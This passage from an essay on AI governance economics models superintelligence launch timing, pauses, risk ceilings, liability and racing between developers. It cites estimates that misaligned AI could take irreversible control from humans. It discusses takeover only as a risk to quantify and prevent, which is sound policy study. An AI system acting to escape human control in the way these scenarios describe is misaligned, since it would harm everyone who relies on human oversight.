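He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would hold their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only options were to launch now or never, launching would raise life expectancy whenever (1 − q) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where q is the risk of killing everyone. This is true when q is below 97 percent. The limit depends heavily on how many years success would add. If it added only 20, the limit would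 be 33 percent.

When safety research can lower the risk, the decision has the same form as Binder's. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence, here 1/40 or 2.5 percent, and m₁ the rate afterward, about 0.07 percent. Life expectancy is highest if the launch happens when

q = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k).

The table gives this limit for several rates of safety progress, along with the waiting times that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reports for four starting risks.

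| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait from 5% | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | none | none | none | none |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

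The optimal wait is longest when research progresses at an intermediate rate. Very productive research needs only a short delay, while a long wait isn't worthwhile if research achieves almost nothing, because people die in the meantime.

Other assumptions change these times considerably. Discounting future years of life at 3 percent a year gives distant benefits less weight. With a starting risk of 50 percent and progress of 1 percent a year, this changes the best choice from launching immediately to waiting 29 years. If there is no progress, the best choice at that risk is never to launch. Discounting matters much less when research is fast.

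If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, waiting becomes less attractive. At a starting risk of 50 percent and progress of 10 percent a year, the wait with discounting is 6.7 years instead of 11.3. It rises to 8.4 years if each additional year of good life counts for less than the one before. This adjustment reflects the fact that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it at once.

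Bostrom advises moving quickly to the point where a developer could build such a system, then pausing briefly before fully deploying it. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He favors pausing late because more capable models may make safety research more productive. He also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good, for example if unused computing power accumulated and made later progress very abrupt.

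### Objections to Bostrom's argument

The most serious objection is that Bostrom's calculation leaves out everyone who has not yet been born. He acknowledges this and defers the wider analysis for later. He also notes that his 2003 work showed that very long delays can be justified if future generations count and waiting makes extinction less likely.

With a starting risk of 20 percent and progress of 10 percent a year, Bostrom's assumptions give a wait of 8 months. Binder's formula gives 29 years, because it uses an extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year where Bostrom's uses a death rate of 2.5 percent. Both views count a person's death as a loss, but only extinction ends the future that Binder's model is meant to protect. Someone who wants to move quickly could dispute the facts by arguing that the extinction risk may be much higher than 0.1 percent a year.

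Other critics object to the comparison with surgery. Hunt and Yampolskiy, and separately Stuart Russell, have likened the development of advanced AI to Russian roulette. Bostrom replies that declining to play roulette is safe, whereas everyone now alive will die without some medical breakthrough. But unlike a surgical patient, who chooses for themselves, a developer would be choosing for people with very different life expectancies. A calculation based on an average of 40 years left does not reflect the conflict between their interests. By the same formula, again with progress of 10 percent a year, someone with five years left should accept a 65 percent risk and someone with 60 years left only 13 percent.

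The benefit is also uncertain. If superintelligence added 20 years of life instead of 1,360, the limit in this example would fall from 19 percent to about 6 percent, and the wait would grow from 8 months to almost 11 years. Bostrom considers 1,400 years conservative because it leaves out progress against accidents and infectious disease, but nobody has shown that any technology can stop ageing.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue for a global ban, disagree with Bostrom less about the logic of his model than about how dangerous it would be to launch superintelligence now and how quickly research could make it safer. They think disaster is almost certain if anyone builds it with present methods. At a starting risk of 99 percent, the best policy in Bostrom's basic model is also never to launch if safety research makes no progress, and to wait 58 years if research lowers the risk by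 0.1 percent a year. Bostrom observes that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

### A ceiling on risk and a deadline for progress

A regulator that wants developers to slow down must decide how much risk to allow and how much delay to accept. The economist Li Gan examines both in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. A *risk ceiling* limits the hazard in any month. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed such a limit, for example 1 percent a month per company. A *deadline* sets the latest date by which the developer must reach each level of capability, so that a rival cannot overtake it.

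Gan's scenario starts when an AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at almost all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this takes 18 months and has a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control. Both figures are the AI Futures Project's judgments, not estimates from data. Other forecasters give much lower probabilities, though often for different events or periods. The forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 25 percent probability that misaligned AI will take over by 2100, and median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 percent.

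The developer divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Safety research builds knowledge that reduces the hazard of every later model. A short pause is worthwhile when the knowledge gained per month, multiplied by the hazard still ahead, exceeds the hazard of keeping the current model in use for a month. This condition is the earlier waiting rule without D, because Gan counts customers' losses separately.

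At the start of the scenario, a month of research at its usual level removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. The cumulative hazard ahead is 1.386, which corresponds to the 75 percent probability. The current model's hazard is only about 0.002 a month, so a month's pause reduces cumulative hazard by about 0.117. The benefit of pausing turns negative shortly before month 16, when the model in use is already dangerous and little development remains for the research to make safer.

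The scenario's ceiling on the state hazard is 4.9 percent a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 57 times that, and it would have to be halved almost six times to reach the ceiling. If all computing power went into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, so the reduction would take at least 17.2 months. If the delay is limited to 12 months, 30 months are available in total, which is enough only if research is at least 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes.

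Gan proposes a policy of learning first, in which the developer puts all its computing power into safety research for 12 months and keeps capability where it is. It then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed, one year late. Computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, so after the delay this path takes one eighth of the developer's computing power instead of half, and the rest can stay on safety research.

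If research is as productive as assumed, the learn-first policy leaves a 2 percent probability of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed. If research is 69 percent as productive as assumed, the learn-first policy just meets the ceiling and leaves an 8 percent probability of catastrophe.

Customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, and almost all of that loss comes at the beginning. They receive nothing for the first 30 months, so their loss over the first two years is 100 percent. If development at full speed took 36 months instead of 18, the five-year loss would be 43 percent.

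A monthly ceiling on hazard can still allow a high total risk. At 4.9 percent a month for 30 months, it would allow a 77 percent probability of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. The learn-first policy does far better because its hazard stays well below the ceiling until near the end. A regulator mainly concerned with total risk would need to limit it directly, as with the cap on cumulative risk for a series of updates.

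### Pausing early or late

Gan's policy puts the pause at the beginning, whereas Bostrom recommends pausing near the end. The better choice depends on how research productivity changes and whether old safety knowledge still applies to new models.

Gan compares start dates for a 12-month pause in which the developer moves its computing power from capability research to safety. If productivity is constant and knowledge keeps its value, pausing immediately is best and lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. If productivity triples over the course of development and half of the early knowledge becomes useless, the best time to start is about month 9, which gives a 27 percent probability of catastrophe, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause. If only one of these changes occurs, the best start is still within about two months of the beginning.

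So there is a case for a late pause, although in this scenario it lowers the risk by only three percentage points. Waiting too long adds much more risk than that, because three quarters of the full-speed hazard falls in the last three months. A developer planning a late pause would therefore need to know how close the end was.

### Why the productivity of safety research decides the result

Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. Gan derives his figure from another AI Futures Project judgment that independent risk assessments and government limits, combined in one system, could lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. He assumes a 12-month pause would have the same effect and calculates how productive research would need to be to achieve it.

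The table shows what a regulator could promise, depending on the lowest productivity it cannot rule out. Productivity is relative to Gan's figure.

| Lowest possible productivity | Can the regulator guarantee the ceiling and the deadline? | Five-year cost to customers |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | no | – |
| 0.57 to 0.69 | unknown | – |
| 0.69 | yes, by learning first | 13% |
| 1 | yes, by learning first for 7.5 months | 4.1% |

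The cheaper policy in the last row also leaves an 8 percent probability of catastrophe, because it builds only enough safety knowledge to meet the ceiling.

A lower full-speed risk doesn't by itself make these limits easier to meet, because Gan sets the ceiling in proportion to that risk. If the ceiling instead stayed at 4.9 percent a month and the full-speed risk were 25 percent, the minimum productivity would fall from 0.57 to about 0.35.

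If safety research achieved nothing, some ways of slowing development would raise the probability of catastrophe. One proposal reserves fixed shares of computing power for customers and safety research, which in the scenario stretches development from 18 to 30 months. Without progress in safety research, this would raise the probability by 5.4 percentage points, because more dangerous models would stay in use for longer. Requiring developers to do their research with older models would raise it by 16.8 points, because most of the extra time would come late in development.

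An early pause could still help a little. Computing power would keep growing during a 12-month pause at the start, so the developer would pass through the later, more dangerous levels faster. In the scenario, this lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if nobody learns anything during the pause. But that result assumes step hazard rises only in proportion to speed. If it rises more steeply, the faster progress after the pause could cancel the benefit.

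If a regulator doesn't know how productive research will be, fixing the allocation of computing power lets it know when each capability will arrive but not how dangerous development will be. A risk ceiling limits the danger but leaves the length of the delay uncertain. Gan simulates one way of enforcing the ceiling, which delays development by 12 months. The delay would be 25 months if research were half as productive as he assumes, and 52 months if it were a quarter as productive.

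Productive research can also make a pause less necessary. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) considers moving computing power from customers to safety research while capability research continues at full speed. Concentrating the extra safety work early lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the full-speed risk is lower. Customers lose the equivalent of about two months of services, and no capability is delayed. The remaining risk is much higher than under the learn-first policy, but a developer that cannot accept a delay could still use this approach.

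## Several developers, and harm that falls on others

A developer that ignores H, the harm that ruin would do to other people, stops later than is best for society. In the running example, if H is 30, it is best for society to stop after 19 updates, but the developer would continue to 49.

| Updates planned | Developer's expected value | Expected harm to others | Value to society |
|---|---|---|---|
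| 19 | 12.94 | 9.56 | 3.38 |
| 49 | 18.21 | 18.85 | −0.64 |

The last 30 updates bring the developer 5.3 on average and do 9.3 of harm to other people, which leaves society slightly worse off than with no updates.

The gap is smaller if other people share the gains. If each update is worth as much to users as to the developer, and ruin would destroy both, society's g is 2 and its stopping point rises to 34 updates, while the developer still stops at 49.

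### Liability, charges and caps

If the law made the developer pay for the full harm a ruinous update caused to others, the developer would lose V + 30 from such an update and would choose to stop after 19 updates. The regulator would not need to know p or g in advance, but a court would need to establish afterwards that the update caused the harm and how large it was.

Under liability, the developer may be unable to pay because ruin has just destroyed V. If its owners have only 10 in other assets, it will make 39 updates. Compulsory insurance would help, except after a disaster large enough to bankrupt the insurer. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, add that a regulator may learn about harm only in the far future, too late for a penalty to influence the developer. They find that penalties of limited size reduce the conflict of interest but do not remove it.

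The regulator could instead charge for each update in advance. The right charge is the expected harm to others, pH, which is 0.6 here. The developer then continues while 0.98 exceeds 0.02V + 0.6, and stops when V reaches 19. Setting this charge requires knowing p and H before any harm occurs, and setting a cap of 19 updates directly also requires knowing g.

The table shows what happens if the regulator misjudges p while the developer knows that it is 2 percent.

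| Regulator's estimate of p | Updates with a charge | Value to society | Updates with a cap | Value to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 34 | 2.2 | 49 | −0.6 |
| 2% | 19 | 3.4 | 19 | 3.4 |
| 3% | 4 | 1.4 | 3 | 1.1 |
| 4% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The charge does better because the developer still uses its own, correct estimate to decide when to stop. If the regulator's estimate were 1 percent, it would set the cap at 69, which is too high to have any effect.

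The cap does better than the charge if the developer is wrong about p. Suppose the regulator correctly charges 0.6, but the developer believes that p is 0.5 percent. It will make 79 updates, with a value to society of −7.9, whereas a cap would still stop it at 19. Under either policy, the developer could combine several changes into one update, so the regulator would need to measure progress by something other than the number of releases.

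### Two firms that share the danger

A rival gives each developer a further reason to continue. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two identical firms that each advance their technology at a constant speed until they stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While the more advanced firm keeps developing, both firms face a hazard of a disaster that would end their profits forever. The hazard disappears once both have stopped. Neither firm counts any harm beyond its own lost profits, so the model leaves out H.

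First consider a firm with no active rival. Let π be its yearly profit, π′ the rate at which development raises that profit, λ the yearly hazard and i the discount rate. If the firm stops now, its future profits are worth π/i. If it continues for a short time dt, it adds π′dt to its yearly profit, which is worth π′dt/i. It also takes a risk of λdt of losing π/i. Continuing pays when

π′/i > λπ/i,

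or, after multiplying by i and dividing by π,

π′/π > λ.

The firm should therefore stop when the proportional growth of its profit falls to the hazard rate. This is the percentage version of the earlier stopping rule, in continuous form.

Fudenberg and Koh find limits on how far development goes in any equilibrium between two active firms, meaning any pair of strategies in which neither firm would gain by changing its own. These limits apply if each firm sees immediately when the other stops.

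The lower limit is the point where a firm would stop if its rival had never advanced. The model assumes that a more advanced rival never reduces a firm's proportional gain from progress, so the last firm still developing has at least as much reason to continue as it would have had without its rival's progress.

The upper limit is the point where a firm level with its rival would stop if it expected the rival to stop immediately. That expectation is optimistic, because a rival that kept going would take back some of the firm's gain from continuing. Once a firm would prefer to stop even with this expectation, either firm can end the race by stopping. The other will see this and have no reason to continue alone.

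In one of the paper's examples, progress raises the value of a firm's product at a rate of 30 percent a year, and a firm that is level with its rival gains another 50 percent a year by taking market share. The hazard starts at 20 percent a year and grows at a rate of 40 percent a year. If the model's unit of time is a year, the formulas give these results.

| Stopping point | Years of development | Probability of disaster |
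|---|---|---|
| Best for both firms if they could commit to stopping together | 1.0 | 22% |
| Lower limit | 1.9 | 44% |
| Upper limit | 3.5 | 78% |

Two firms advancing together take no market share from each other, so their profits grow by only 30 percent a year, and the hazard reaches that rate after one year. Both would gain from agreeing to stop then, but unless the agreement were binding, each would want to continue once the other had stopped. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh construct for moderate competition like this, both firms continue to the upper limit.

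### Why each firm wants the other to stop too

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach.

Another example in *Racing to Ruin* shows why both answers make sense. Each firm's own progress raises its profit by 50 percent a year, and its rival's progress lowers that profit by 25 percent a year. The discount rate is 10 percent, and the hazard is 1 a year, or a 63 percent chance of disaster within a year. The table shows what a firm's future is worth, in multiples of its current yearly profit.

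| | Rival stops now | Rival never stops |
|---|---|---|
| Firm stops now | 10 | 0.74 |
| Firm never stops | 1.67 | 1.18 |

A firm should stop if its rival does, because the danger ends only if both stop. If the rival continues, stopping just lets the rival get ahead.

If each firm can immediately see the other stop, a firm that stops first knows that its rival will follow, so it can expect 10.

Delays make this less certain. Suppose a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. Stopping first is worth 9.1 if the delay averages a month and 4.7 if it averages a year, both far better than racing forever. If the delay averages more than 15 years, stopping first is worth less than racing, and both firms racing until disaster is an equilibrium. The limit is this long because the hazard is so high. With a lower hazard of 0.6 a year, it would be 7 years.

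Even with short delays, each firm would rather stop second, because the second firm gets ahead by continuing until it learns that the first has stopped. Both may therefore continue past the upper limit for a while. Fudenberg and Koh show that if detection is fast enough, the expected overshoot is small and shrinks roughly in proportion to the average delay.

### When firms doubt each other

A firm may also fear that its rival is irrational and will never stop. The results then depend on how likely each firm thinks the other is to be rational. In the same example, with an average delay of two years, this level of trust divides into three zones.

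| Probability that the rival is rational | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium |
| 9% to 17% | There is one equilibrium in which rational firms stop at once and another in which they race until disaster |
| Above 17% | Rational firms can stop at once, and the chance that two of them race forever has an upper limit, which falls as trust rises |

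If each firm thinks the other has a 50 percent chance of being rational, that upper limit is about 4 percent. The boundaries are low because, in this example, stopping together is worth so much more than racing that even a small chance of success justifies the attempt.

Faster detection has two opposing effects. It makes stopping first more attractive, because a rational rival follows sooner, but it also reduces what a firm loses by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped. If the rival has already stopped, a firm that waits for proof gets 5.5 instead of 10 when the delay averages two years, but 9.6 when it averages a month. Waiting also protects the firm from stopping alone, but if both firms wait for proof, neither stops.

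Suppose each firm thinks the other has an 8 percent chance of being rational. If the average detection delay is longer than about 28 months, both can still stop together, because waiting for proof is not worthwhile. With a delay between 7 and 28 months, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Being the first to stop becomes worthwhile only when the delay is shorter than 7 months. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore make things worse if firms trust each other very little. At this level of trust, two rational firms have up to a 30 percent chance of racing forever even if detection is instant.

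### What the race model depends on

These results rely on the hazard ending when development stops. If the technology remains dangerous in use, stopping avoids only the additional risk from going further. Fudenberg and Koh show that the firm in the upper-limit calculation then stops when its profit growth falls to

λ′/(i + λ),

where λ′ is the rate at which the hazard is rising. A high but constant hazard never gives it a reason to stop. Raising the hazard by the same amount at every level even prolongs the race, because firms that already expect disaster have less future profit to protect. In the market-share example, the right side never exceeds 40 percent a year, while profit grows at 80 percent, so there is no longer any upper limit.

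The model also assumes that both firms know the hazard and that only the more advanced firm's technology creates risk. Fudenberg and Koh suspect that if the less advanced firm's technology also created risk, one firm stopping first could encourage the other to race for longer, because the other would face less danger.

The upper limit also holds only if stopping is permanent. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let firms pause and resume. In this version, a safety threshold rises at a fixed rate, and there is danger only when the leading firm is above it. Firms can pace themselves by advancing no faster than the threshold. Of racing and pacing, only racing can be an equilibrium when the danger is low, either can be when it is intermediate, and only pacing can be when it is high.

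Suppose two firms are level, their profits grow by 25 percent a year at full speed, safety advances at 40 percent of that speed, and the hazard above the threshold is constant. Pacing cuts profit growth by 15 percentage points, to 10 percent a year, so both firms earn more by racing if the hazard is below 15 percent a year. This calculation leaves out H, the harm to others. Pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms counted any of that harm. It is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm that breaks the pace can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

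### A limit that changes with the evidence

If firms do not stop in time, a regulator may have to set a limit. The earlier comparison favoured a charge when the developer knew p, but the developer may have learned very little about the danger. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule with the best worst-case result for a regulator that does not know how the developer learns. Their model has one developer, which wants to go at least as far as the regulator does on any given evidence.

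The best rule combines a fixed entry fee with a hard limit. The fee brings in revenue but does not affect when the developer stops. Below the limit, the developer pays nothing extra for further progress, so it can still stop in response to bad news. If the news is bad enough to make it stop, the more cautious regulator would want it to stop too. At the limit, the developer has to stop however good the news is.

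The limit guards against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism, where the developer is confident enough to continue but the regulator, with the same belief, would stop. This can happen after a run of successful updates. With the earlier Beta(2, 98) prior, both would estimate p at 1.4 percent after 38 successes. If H is 30, society should stop at that point, but a developer that ignores H would make another 60 updates.

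Without a limit, the damage may be unbounded. In one of Koh and Sanguanmoo's examples, the developer's gains and losses grow in proportion to the amount of development, while the harm to others grows with its square. Suppose the developer gains 1 from each unit of development if the technology is beneficial and loses 1 if it is harmful. If it is harmful, others also lose a tenth of the square of the total number of units. A developer that is 51 percent sure the technology is beneficial will develop as much as it can. At 100 units, it expects to gain 2, while others expect to lose 490.

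A tax of 0.5 per unit would not solve this. The developer would now need to be more than 75 percent sure, but if the evidence left it 76 percent sure, others would still expect to lose 240. A tax that rose steeply enough with each unit would work, because it would eventually act as a limit.

If the regulator is also learning, the best limit changes as its own beliefs change. Suppose it starts with the Beta(2, 98) prior and a limit of 38 updates. If it ran 100 tests comparable to real updates and found no ruinous failure, it could raise the limit to 138. If the first test showed a ruinous failure, the limit would fall to 4, and a developer that had already passed that point would have to stop immediately. The developer's confidence should not affect the limit, because a weakly optimistic developer could sincerely ask for a higher one.

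The limit that gives this protection will also sometimes stop a project that the regulator and the developer would both continue if the regulator knew what the developer knows. A regulator that understood how the developer learns might find a better rule.

### If the limit covers only some developers

Koh and Sanguanmoo's model includes no rival developer, so it does not address the objection that a limit binds only those it covers. In the market-share example, if a regulator stops only one firm after a year, the other continues alone until about 2.3 years. The probability of disaster is then 54 percent, compared with 78 percent at the upper limit and 22 percent if the regulator stops both.

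Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds a similar pattern with three competing labs. The model uses the takeoff scenario from his earlier work on risk ceilings. Each lab counts only its share of the danger it adds, and arriving earlier improves its chance of leading the market. A lab accepts another month of delay only if that lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083, though a reduction of 0.0025 would be enough for all three labs together. Most of the difference comes from the contest for market leadership.

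If one lab slows to the pace that would be best for all three, the other two cut the share of their computing power that they spend on capability research only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. If a rule held all three labs to that pace, the probability would fall to 6 percent, so one lab slowing down alone achieves about 27 percent of that reduction. The speed of the race is an assumption.

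So the objection is a strong argument for covering every leading developer, but a partial limit still reduces the risk in both models. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, covers several of the leading developers. It commits them to internal controls and outside audits, but it has no penalties and does not limit their speed. Gan concludes that it would leave their reasons for racing essentially unchanged, though better safety work could still lower the risk.

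Foreign developers are harder to cover with a limit. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) considers a leading country and a follower that is six months behind and learns partly from the leader's advances. Some domestic limits reduce the leader's own risk but make the global risk higher than it would be with no limit, because they slow the leader late in development and let the follower catch up when both have very capable systems.

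A mutual pause avoids this problem if each country can detect a secret advance in time to respond. It can last only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the pause. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the time the follower would need to catch up with the paused leader falls from 12 months at the start to under 6 months two years later. In Gan's example, the agreement can last almost 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to nearly 32 months, while doubling it makes an agreement impossible even at the start.
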